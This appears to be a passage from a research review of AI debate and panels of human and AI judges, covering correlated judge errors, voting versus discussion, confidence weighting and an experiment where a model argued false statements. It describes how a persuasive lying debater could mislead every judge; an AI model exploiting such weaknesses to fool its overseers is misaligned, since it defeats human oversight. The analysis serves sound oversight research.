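In the closest test so far, Carro and colleagues found that discussion after an AI debate barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Their debates concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who knows the answer can tell the others, but cannot demonstrate it to them as Ines can with the hospital figures.

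## How independent panels of AI judges are

Training a debater can take far more verdicts than people can supply. At the $5.40 per judgement that Khan and colleagues paid, 100,000 debates would cost $540,000 with one human judge each and $1.62 million with three. Researchers who test AI systems have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study that needed more than 10,000 judgements, because it had 300 patient records, ten AI models and four scores for each model's output. Expert panels could not score everything, so the researchers had three AI models do it and averaged their scores. The AI judges generally agreed with the experts on the outputs both had scored, but were consistently stricter.

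A developer can easily afford nine AI judges, but whether nine are worth having depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### The case for mixed panels

At first, researchers mostly used one large model as the judge, usually GPT-4, although models tend to favour their own outputs. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, hoped that judges from different companies would cancel out each other's favouritism. They formed a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) that are now long out of date. The judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows how well they agreed with human annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

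| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. But Haiku alone did almost as well as the panel, and slightly better on HotpotQA, so most of the gain came from replacing GPT-4. GPT-4 also did worse partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its agreement score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

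### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli measured how much independent information a mixed panel provides. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar on stage", then "A man is performing" follows from it and "The stage is empty" contradicts it. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

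The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item.

Kohli repeated the test on two more datasets with 100 human labels per item, and on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two AI replies.

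| Test set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choose between two hypotheses) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction for MNLI is higher than Condorcet's formula would give for nine judges of this quality, because MNLI has three labels and the wrong votes can split between the two incorrect ones.

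The best judge beat the panel on three of the four sets. However, a developer needs an answer key to identify that judge, and choosing the best of nine after seeing the scores favours whichever judge was lucky. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so the panel's vote still beat a randomly picked judge by an average of 4.5 points there.

Using different companies' models hardly helped. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth even less, 1.93 votes. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference.

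### Shared difficulty or shared error

Judges' errors can be correlated simply because some questions are hard for everyone. To allow for this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group when a given label was correct. A simulation drew the nine votes separately at those rates, so the simulated judges all did worse on the harder groups but were otherwise independent. The simulated panel produced the 94% prediction for MNLI. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulated and real panels' scores, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups.

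In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of the same difficulty. This kept the judges' error rates but broke any link between their mistakes on particular items. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the original.

Both tests assume that human disagreement is a good measure of difficulty, but an item that people find easy could still mislead every model. In the invented example with ordinary and misleading debates, the judges err independently within each kind. If the debates were instead grouped by something unrelated to whether they are misleading, the judges' errors would still be correlated in every group. Kohli's results therefore show that models share errors that human disagreement doesn't predict, but not whether those errors come from a common flaw in the models or from features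 of the items that are hard for any model.

Both cases harm a vote equally. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy, because a human judge might catch a mistake on an item that only models find hard.

The human labels are also a problem on items without a clear answer. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items where people disagreed most. But ambiguity cannot be the main cause of the correlation between judges, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

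### The comparison with people

Kohli also estimated that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sets with human labels. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100. No single group of ten people judged all the items, so the figures can't show how much the members of a particular panel would have in common.

The choice of correct answer also favours people, because a mistake that most annotators made counts as correct. The comparison misses these mistakes, which are the ones a debater would most like to exploit. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that human panels would be more independent when judging debates.

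### Better ways to count the votes

Kohli tried three alternatives to a majority vote. One, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. The other two use known answers. One of these weights judges by accuracy, and the other gives less weight to judges whose errors resemble those of other judges.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
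| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted against similar errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes, but weighting by accuracy was a weak test of this. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%. With these as weights, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst have 3.30, so the best four can never outvote the other five, and the weights could do little except break ties. On SNLI, giving all the weight to the best judge would have raised accuracy by 6.5 points. None of the three methods used the judges' confidence, so the paper doesn't test confidence-weighted voting.

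Even a correlated panel helps identify doubtful answers. On MNLI, all nine judges chose the same label for 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the panel was wrong 36.9% of the time. A developer who rewarded debaters only after unanimous verdicts would discard about two thirds of the items but reduce the error rate from 28% to 9%.

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested juries of up to six models that accepted an AI-written database query only if every member called it correct. Small juries of strong models accepted fewer faulty queries and still passed many good ones, though the results depended heavily on which models were on the jury. In training, however, if debates on which the judges disagree were discarded, arguments that fool every judge would make up a larger share of a lying debater's successes.

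### Larger panels and stronger judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that a panel of 32 models was worth 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. These figures are no better than Kohli's for nine judges, though the two panels had different members.

They also compared the split among the judges with the split among the 100 human labels. The 32 models matched the human split about as closely as two to four randomly chosen human labels would. If AI judges agree with each other more than the evidence warrants, a doubtful answer can earn nearly the full reward under a scheme like the one Kenton and colleagues used, where a debater's reward is its share of the votes.

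Instead of having nine judges vote on one debate, a developer could have one judge decide each of nine debates. This would probably average out more of the random error over a training run, but neither plan removes a mistake that all the judges share.

Choosing the members carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models, on the three sets and a fourth about toxic comments. The panel of the most accurate individual models was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with weaker models that made different mistakes raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck. Still, this is another reason not to select judges by how often they agree with the consensus.

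Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. But more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the judges with newer and better models may therefore reduce errors while making the remaining ones more alike.

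Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In a debate, a false answer that the judge would have given starts with the same advantage.

*SLMJury* shows how little a vote can add when the judges are already good. Sixteen small models judged whether solutions written by other AI models were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time. Even with about 65,000 judgements per judge, the difference of 0.06 percentage points could be due to chance.

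### When one judge malfunctions

Panels do better when a judge fails in a way that the others don't. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studied AI judges that rate a response on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Some ratings are useless because the judge produces unreadable output or gives everything top marks. In one data set, the smallest judge's output was unreadable for a third of the items.

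A broken judge can distort an average. If two judges rate an answer 4 and a broken one rates it 0, the average is 2.7 but the median is still 4. Acharya and colleagues use the geometric median, which extends the median to several qualities at once by finding the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' ratings.

One test of the geometric median replaced 30% of each judge's ratings with random extremes. Using the geometric median to combine the ratings of three small models then gave a typical error of 1.18 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.45 for averaging the same ratings. A single model eighteen times the panel's combined size, with the same share of its ratings corrupted, had an error of 1.55. When no ratings were corrupted, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the average.

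In a majority vote between two answers, one broken judge cannot outvote two others, but in a confidence-weighted vote it can. Suppose two AI judges correctly choose North with confidence 40 and 45, and a third always reports 100 for whichever answer comes first. If South comes first, it wins by 100 to 85. Developers who weight votes by confidence should therefore limit how much any one judge can count, or drop judges whose confidence hardly varies.

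However, the experiment corrupted each judge separately, so two sound ratings often outweighed a bad one. If an argument misleads every judge, there are no sound ratings, and taking the median doesn't help. The researchers estimated that the three-judge panels were worth only about 1.5 independent judges.

### Discussion among AI judges

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI judges do better when they discuss a case than when they just vote. In each panel, seven copies of one model answered separately, then read each other's responses and answered again. They repeated this until they all agreed, or took a majority vote if they still disagreed after ten rounds. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with a majority vote without discussion.

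| Model | BIG-Bench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −4.4 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.8 | −1.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | +0.8 | +1.9 | +4.1 | +2.3 |

Discussion helped in 12 of these 16 cases, but the average gain was only 0.2 points because the losses were typically larger than the gains. Most of the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the strongest of the four models, improved on every test, which is the most encouraging result. Stronger models may be better at recognising a correct argument, which "truth wins" requires.

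Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats a majority vote under certain assumptions, including that at least one judge starts out reasoning correctly about the question. This assumption fails when all the judges share a mistake, and on 5% of the MNLI items, all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong. The losses in the table show that the assumptions can fail in practice.

After two rounds of discussion, most panels were either entirely right or entirely wrong. If a developer rewards debaters by their share of the votes, such a discussion pushes most rewards to 0 or 1. A debater who persuaded five of the seven judges of a false answer would have received 0.71 before the discussion, but receives 1 if the other two then give in.

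In the *SLMJury* experiments, discussion made judges less accurate. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Groups of identical models were 0.7 to 0.8 points less accurate than one such model alone, and the best mixed group was 3.3 points below its strongest member. The judges had the correct answer and only had to check whether the student's solution matched it, so they had little to learn from each other but could still be misled by a judge who was confidently wrong.

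### Voting or consensus after a discussion

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ending a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small, old model, played different experts and discussed a question. They finished either by voting or by reaching consensus, which meant agreement by a majority, two thirds or all three. The table gives the average score for each approach.

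| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. They suggest that consensus makes the models check each other's facts, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open. But the voting groups also talked longer. They could vote only after the third round and took 3.4 rounds on average, while groups seeking consensus stopped after an average of 1.4. On the murder mysteries, consensus did no better than one model reasoning alone, perhaps because the group accepted an early suggestion and never discussed the others.

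When the models could vote for as many answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, and 59% of those votes produced no decision. If judges this agreeable had to reach agreement, they might just accept whatever the first speaker says. Results improved by up to 3.3% when each model drafted an answer before seeing the others' answers, which supports collecting separate answers first. All these groups talked before they decided, so the experiment does not compare discussion with an independent vote.

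### What an opponent would change

None of these experiments assigned an AI system to argue for the wrong answer. The worse reply in a RewardBench pair may look attractive, and a student's wrong solution includes reasons for its conclusion, but no one answers the other side or adapts to the judge in either case. The *RoPoLL* experiments corrupted the judges' ratings, not the material they were judging.

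An opposing debater could make the judges' errors more or less alike. An honest debater who points out a common misreading might correct most of the panel at once, and the remaining errors could be more random. A persuasive liar could mislead every judge in the same way. One of Kohli's results suggests that written reasoning does not automatically make judges more independent. When the nine models reasoned step by step before answering, their average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Each model in that test read only its own reasoning, whereas debate judges all read the same arguments.

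## The 2026 experiment that compared the formats on AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested single judges, votes and deliberating panels on debates in which an AI system argued for a false answer. They used both people and AI models as judges. They report that a confidence-weighted vote was the most accurate format for people, and that no panel format reliably made AI judges more accurate. The result for people is weaker than it sounds, mainly because the participants did not cast votes.

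### Questions, debates and judges

The questions came from ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each area had a true general statement and a false one, for example that humans have achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth and that they have not. Each area also had several pairs of specific statements, about 100 pairs in total. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the false one was that it never produced any plasma. Carro and colleagues wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general statement and to match the true specific statement in length and detail. They did not have experts check the statements.

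Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two specific statements in three rounds of short arguments. Neither could concede, and each had to argue as if the general statement on its side were true. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did. The honest debater mentioned that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater argued that no reliable supersonic airliner existed, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This argument is valid but relies on a false premise, and judges were not allowed to look anything up.

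Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, although the sample sizes in their results add up to 493. Each person first said which general statement they believed. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before the debate and again after it. About two thirds of the pre-debate choices matched the person's general belief.

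There were five conditions:

- One group had a consultancy instead of a debate.
- A second group read a debate and answered alone.
- A third group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question from the same area.
- A fourth group read a debate and then discussed it in chat rooms of two to four people.
- In the last group, each person read a debate and then discussed it with two AI models.

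The discussions among people lasted 3 to 10 minutes. A researcher joined each room as a coordinator and posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part. The participants did not have to agree, and nobody told them whether the others in the room were people or AI systems.

### Results for human judges

| Format | Unit scored | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
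|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

After a correction for the number of tests, the gains from debate were statistically significant for single judges and both kinds of vote, but not for the two discussion conditions.

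Debate corrected many more single judges than it misled. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched to the true answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the false one. Consultancy changed more minds but did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% as 16 of 39 people moved from wrong to right and 18 of 41 from right to wrong. Consultancy also raised average confidence more than debate did (from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68), so a developer who chose between the two procedures by how sure people felt afterwards would choose the wrong one.

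People who read a debate on one question and then answered a different question were right 58.4% of the time, up from 50.6% before the debate. This difference could be due to chance.

### How much the votes added

Carro and colleagues computed the votes afterwards rather than running a separate voting condition. They formed artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and used the answers these people gave after the debate and before any discussion. Some members came from the single-judge condition and others from the two discussion conditions, so the votes and the discussions partly rest on the same answers.

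Before the discussions began, everyone in these three conditions had read a debate and answered alone. Yet accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the single-judge condition, 11.0 points among those who would later talk with other people, and 3.8 points among those who would later talk with AI models. Because the formats did not yet differ, these differences must come from chance or from differences in the people and the questions. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after reading it, which is a better estimate for a single human judge than the figures for any one condition.

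A rough calculation that is not in the paper shows what to expect from a vote. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, Condorcet's formula gives their majority an accuracy of

3 × 0.586² − 2 × 0.586³ = 62.8%

The artificial groups reached 62.5%, almost exactly this figure. But they used only 216 of the 324 answers, and the accuracy of those 216 may have been slightly higher or lower than 58.6%.

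The match does not show that the judges' errors were independent. If all three members of each group had always given the same answer, the vote would have been right 58.6% of the time. With 72 groups, the standard error of the observed figure is 5.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between 58.6% and the accuracy expected if errors were fully independent. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how often human judges of the same debate make the same mistake. Measuring this would take many more debates, with several judges on each.

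The calculation does help explain why voting appears to gain so much. Carro and colleagues compare each format's accuracy before and after the debate, and both votes gained 19.4 points. Most of that gain comes from the debate rather than the vote. Among the 216 people in the groups, 43 switched to the true answer and 15 to the false one, a net gain of 13 points. When judges are right about half the time, a majority vote of three multiplies small changes in their accuracy by about 1.5, which turns 13 points into 19. Part of the gain comes from a lower starting point, because when people are usually wrong, their majority is wrong even more often. Voting itself adds about four points, the difference between 58.6% accuracy for individuals and 62.5% for groups.

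Confidence weighting improved on the majority vote by less than three percentage points. With it, 47 of the 72 groups were correct (65.3%), compared with 45 under the majority vote. It already had a two-group lead before the debate.

### Votes against discussion

Most of the advantage of voting over discussion arises because votes were scored by group and discussions by person. If three people who had discussed the debate had then taken a majority vote, it would have been 62.2% accurate if they always agreed and about 68% accurate if their errors were still independent. The true figure is probably between the two, so a panel that talked and then voted might have matched or beaten both of the artificial votes.

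The people who discussed the debate with each other also had an advantage, because 77 of the 127 had started with the true general belief and 50 with the false one. The single judges and the voting groups were split almost evenly. With the two belief groups weighted equally, the deliberators' accuracy would have been 60.4% before they talked and 59.7% after.

None of these adjustments puts one format clearly ahead. Detecting a true difference of three percentage points between two formats would take about 4,000 verdicts from each. Carro and colleagues had planned their sample size to detect a medium-sized interaction between the condition and people's prior beliefs, which required 200 people.

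The before-and-after comparison within the discussion condition is more informative, because it follows the same people. Before they talked, 80 of the 127 were right. During the discussion, 7 of those switched to the false answer and 6 of the other 47 switched to the true one, leaving 79 right. Discussion therefore had almost no effect on accuracy, though it took three to ten minutes of everyone's time, including a coordinator's. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

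So few people may have changed their minds for several reasons. Everyone had already committed to an answer twice. Some rooms had only two people, and two independent judges who are each right 63% of the time will agree in more than half of debates, leaving them little to argue about. Participants had no documents to check, so someone who remembered that Concorde carried paying passengers couldn't prove it to the others. A longer discussion, or one in which people could look things up, might have changed more minds. Carro and colleagues also never required people to agree, so the experiment doesn't show how forced consensus would affect a human panel.

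### People who started with the false belief

The results for people who already believed the false general statement are the most relevant to a developer worried about persuasive but wrong arguments, because those people had a reason to find the false side convincing.

| Format | Right before the debate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Majority vote, most members with the false belief | 19.4% | 41.7% |
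| Confidence-weighted vote, most members with the false belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |
| Discussion among people | 30.0% | 48.0% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Voting has no advantage here. After the debate, these judges were still wrong more often than right, and Condorcet's theorem predicts that a majority vote of such judges will be slightly less accurate than a single judge. Each row covers only 36 to 50 people or groups, so the order of the formats could easily change in a new sample. But voting's overall lead comes entirely from groups in which most members had the true general belief. The majority vote in those groups was right 83.3% of the time after the debate.

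The debate still helped people with the false belief, more than doubling the accuracy of the single judges, but it did not raise their accuracy above one half. A better debate or better judges might therefore help more in these cases than a different way of counting votes.

### Confidence as a guide to accuracy

People's confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. In the combined data from single judges and deliberators, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of judgements met it. A developer could use a confidence threshold to withhold rewards after doubtful verdicts.

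This supports confidence weighting more convincingly than the two extra correct groups do. However, Carro and colleagues measured it over debates of all kinds, and the published figures don't separate out questions that most people get wrong. Koriat's results suggest that the surest people are wrong most often on those questions. Discussion may also make confidence less informative, since it raised confidence without raising accuracy. For a developer weighting human votes, the confidence people report before discussion is probably safer to use.

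### One person with two AI models

In the mixed rooms, one person talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model argued for one of the two statements in up to three turns of 50 words. The person was in effect joining three more short rounds of debate, rather than talking with fellow judges who were still deciding.

Nine people switched to the true answer during this discussion and six to the false one, which raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%. The change could be due to chance. The AI models became less accurate. Accuracy among models with the true general belief fell from 98.8% right after the debate to 88.4% after the discussion, and among those with the false one it fell from 32.6% to 24.4%. The models' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, even among those that were usually wrong. A person on such a panel could easily mistake a model's steady confidence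 for knowledge.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

The AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, but the experiment needed some judges who started out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, the main AI judge, was right on about 85% of the questions before it read any debate. Carro and colleagues therefore told each judge that it believed either the true or the false general statement, and that it should "respond authentically from this perspective". Before the verdict, they told the judge not to rely on its general knowledge, and to revise its belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

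The assigned beliefs largely determined the answers. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 as a single judge was right 91.4% of the time when assigned the true belief and 13.1% when assigned the false one. After the debate, it was right 93.4% and 8.1% of the time, respectively. The debate moved the model slightly further towards its assigned belief, whereas among people it corrected many false beliefs.

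A model told to hold a false belief is a poor substitute for a judge misled by a debater. It may be able to answer correctly but give the wrong answer because it is following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions.

Results without assigned beliefs avoid this difficulty, though they leave less room for improvement.

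| Judge | Assigned belief | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Half true, half false | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | Half true, half false | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Half true, half false | 50.3% | 60.1% |

The gains for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one, were statistically significant, but the losses for Claude Sonnet 4 were not. The claim in the paper's title, that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, therefore fits its main judge better than it fits some of the others. All these judges are now old models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate did better than consultancy on code, logic and mathematics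 once the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Three much smaller models did not gain from debate, and the order of the arguments strongly affected them. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. A panel of copies that all read the arguments in the same order would share this error, and a vote would make it worse. Half of the copies could read them in reverse order instead, which would take no extra computation. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either position.

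### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues again assigned beliefs to the judges on the panels. Two panels judged each debate, one with a majority for the true belief and one with a majority for the false belief. The majority was two to one in panels of three and four to three in panels of seven. The uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the mixed panels drew on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

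| Panel | Unit scored | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | Panel | 50.5% | 53.8% | – |
| Seven copies, majority vote | Panel | 52.5% | 56.3% | – |
| Three copies, confidence-weighted vote | Panel | 52.5% | 55.3% | – |
| Seven copies, confidence-weighted vote | Panel | 63.1% | 62.1% | – |
| Three copies, forced consensus | Panel | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
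| Three copies, no forced consensus | Each judge | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, no forced consensus | Each judge | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, no forced consensus | Each judge | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, no forced consensus | Each judge | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that larger panels were no more accurate, but their design made it almost impossible for the uniform panels to improve with size. Going from three judges to seven added two with the true belief and two with the false belief, so the same side kept the majority. Suppose judges with the true belief are right 93% of the time and judges with the false belief 8% of the time, as in the single-judge test, and that their remaining errors are independent. A majority vote of three would then be right in 88% of the panels with a true-belief majority and 14% of the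 others, or 51% overall, compared with 52% for a majority vote of seven. The result shows what happens when a panel's majority shares a mistake, but it isn't evidence about larger panels drawn at random from judges who are usually right.

The seven copies with a confidence-weighted vote are an exception, at 62.1%. Carro and colleagues added up people's raw confidence numbers but rescaled the AI judges' numbers first, as Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) did in *ReConcile*. Chen and colleagues found that rescaling worked only slightly better than using the raw numbers or an ordinary majority vote.

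The weighted vote of seven judges was already right 63.1% of the time before the debate. Judges with the true belief tended to be a few points more confident than those with the false one, so three of them could sometimes outweigh four opponents. This is probably because the models' own knowledge supports the true belief and conflicts with the false one. The advantage might disappear on questions beyond the models' knowledge.

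The AI judges' confidence generally depended much more on their assigned belief than on whether their answer was correct. After the debate, judges were about 10 points more confident when their answer fitted their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Judges assigned the false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Weighting AI votes by confidence is therefore dangerous when many of the judges share a false belief.

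### Forced consensus

Forced consensus did worst. The panels discussed the debate for three rounds, with instructions to agree at the end, and their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. Almost all of the drop came from panels where most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Accuracy barely changed in panels where most judges held the false belief, going from 7.6% to 8.1%.

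Much of the drop in accuracy may have come from deadlocks rather than from panels agreeing on the false answer. Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. These made up 4.1% of the panels, or about 16 out of 386, and the whole drop in accuracy amounts to 19 panels. If a majority vote had settled the deadlocked panels, the final accuracy would have been between 44.0% and 48.2%. A deadlock also does less harm than a false verdict in training, because a developer could give no reward after a deadlock.

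The gap between forced consensus (44.0%) and a majority vote (53.8%) also has two parts of about equal size. Before any discussion, the majority view on the consensus panels was right only 49.0% of the time. The judges on these panels had the same model, kinds of belief and sort of debates as the voters, but different instructions. The voters were told that they were casting a vote on a jury, and the panel judges that they would have to reach a collective decision. The instructions may have affected the answers, and only the other half of the gap can come from the discussion.

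Even so, the results give no reason to force copies of one model to agree. With deadlocks treated as generously as possible, the panels were still slightly less accurate after they talked than before.

### Which judges gave way

Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended strongly to conform when they discussed the debates. In panels of three that did not have to agree, 25.1% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed their answers.

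Conformity alone would not favour the false answer, since half of the panels had a majority for the truth. But correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones:

| Panel, no forced consensus | Minority judges with the true belief who left the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
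| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels of three, minority judges who were correct were also slightly more confident than those who were wrong, yet they switched to the majority's answer more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may sometimes be more persuasive than true ones, which would contradict the claim behind AI debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

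This evidence is too weak to support a firm conclusion. The difference between correct and wrong minorities in the uniform panels was not statistically significant after correction. Carro and colleagues offer another explanation, that the judges with the false belief may have held to their instructions more firmly. These judges were also arguing with each other, without an opponent whose job was to expose errors, so we can't infer much from their discussions about how well a liar would do in a debate.

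The conformity itself is much better established and is enough to explain why discussion did not help. If minority judges yield because they are outnumbered, discussion only makes a panel more certain of the answer it would have chosen by voting. On a panel of copies, a lone judge like Ines would have about a one-in-four chance of giving up the right answer and a smaller chance of persuading both other judges.

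### Mixed panels

Only mixed panels clearly gained from discussion. In mixed panels of seven, judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in uniform panels it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The gain and the difference between the two kinds of panel were both statistically significant. In panels of three, discussion raised accuracy from 59.5% to 63.1%, but this could be due to chance.

The mixed panels' gain may not come from using several models. Carro and colleagues also gave every judge in those panels a random persona, made up of a disability status, religion, race, gender and political affiliation, but gave none to the judges in the uniform panels. They say they cannot tell which change produced the gain. Testing panels of different models without personas, and panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with personas, would separate the two causes.

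Judges in the mixed panels were also more accurate before the debate. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 51% in the uniform panels, because they were the least likely to adopt a false belief they had been assigned. Some judges who had been told to believe the false statement gave the right answer anyway, and they could have used what they knew to help the others drop their assigned belief. If so, the benefit would depend on having at least one model that knows the answer, but developers want debate for questions where no judge does.

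The improvement is also smaller when measured from before the judges read the debate. Those in the mixed panels of seven were right 61.3% of the time at that point, so the debate and the discussion together added only three points. The debate appeared to lower their accuracy by three points, though that could be chance, and the discussion then raised it by six.

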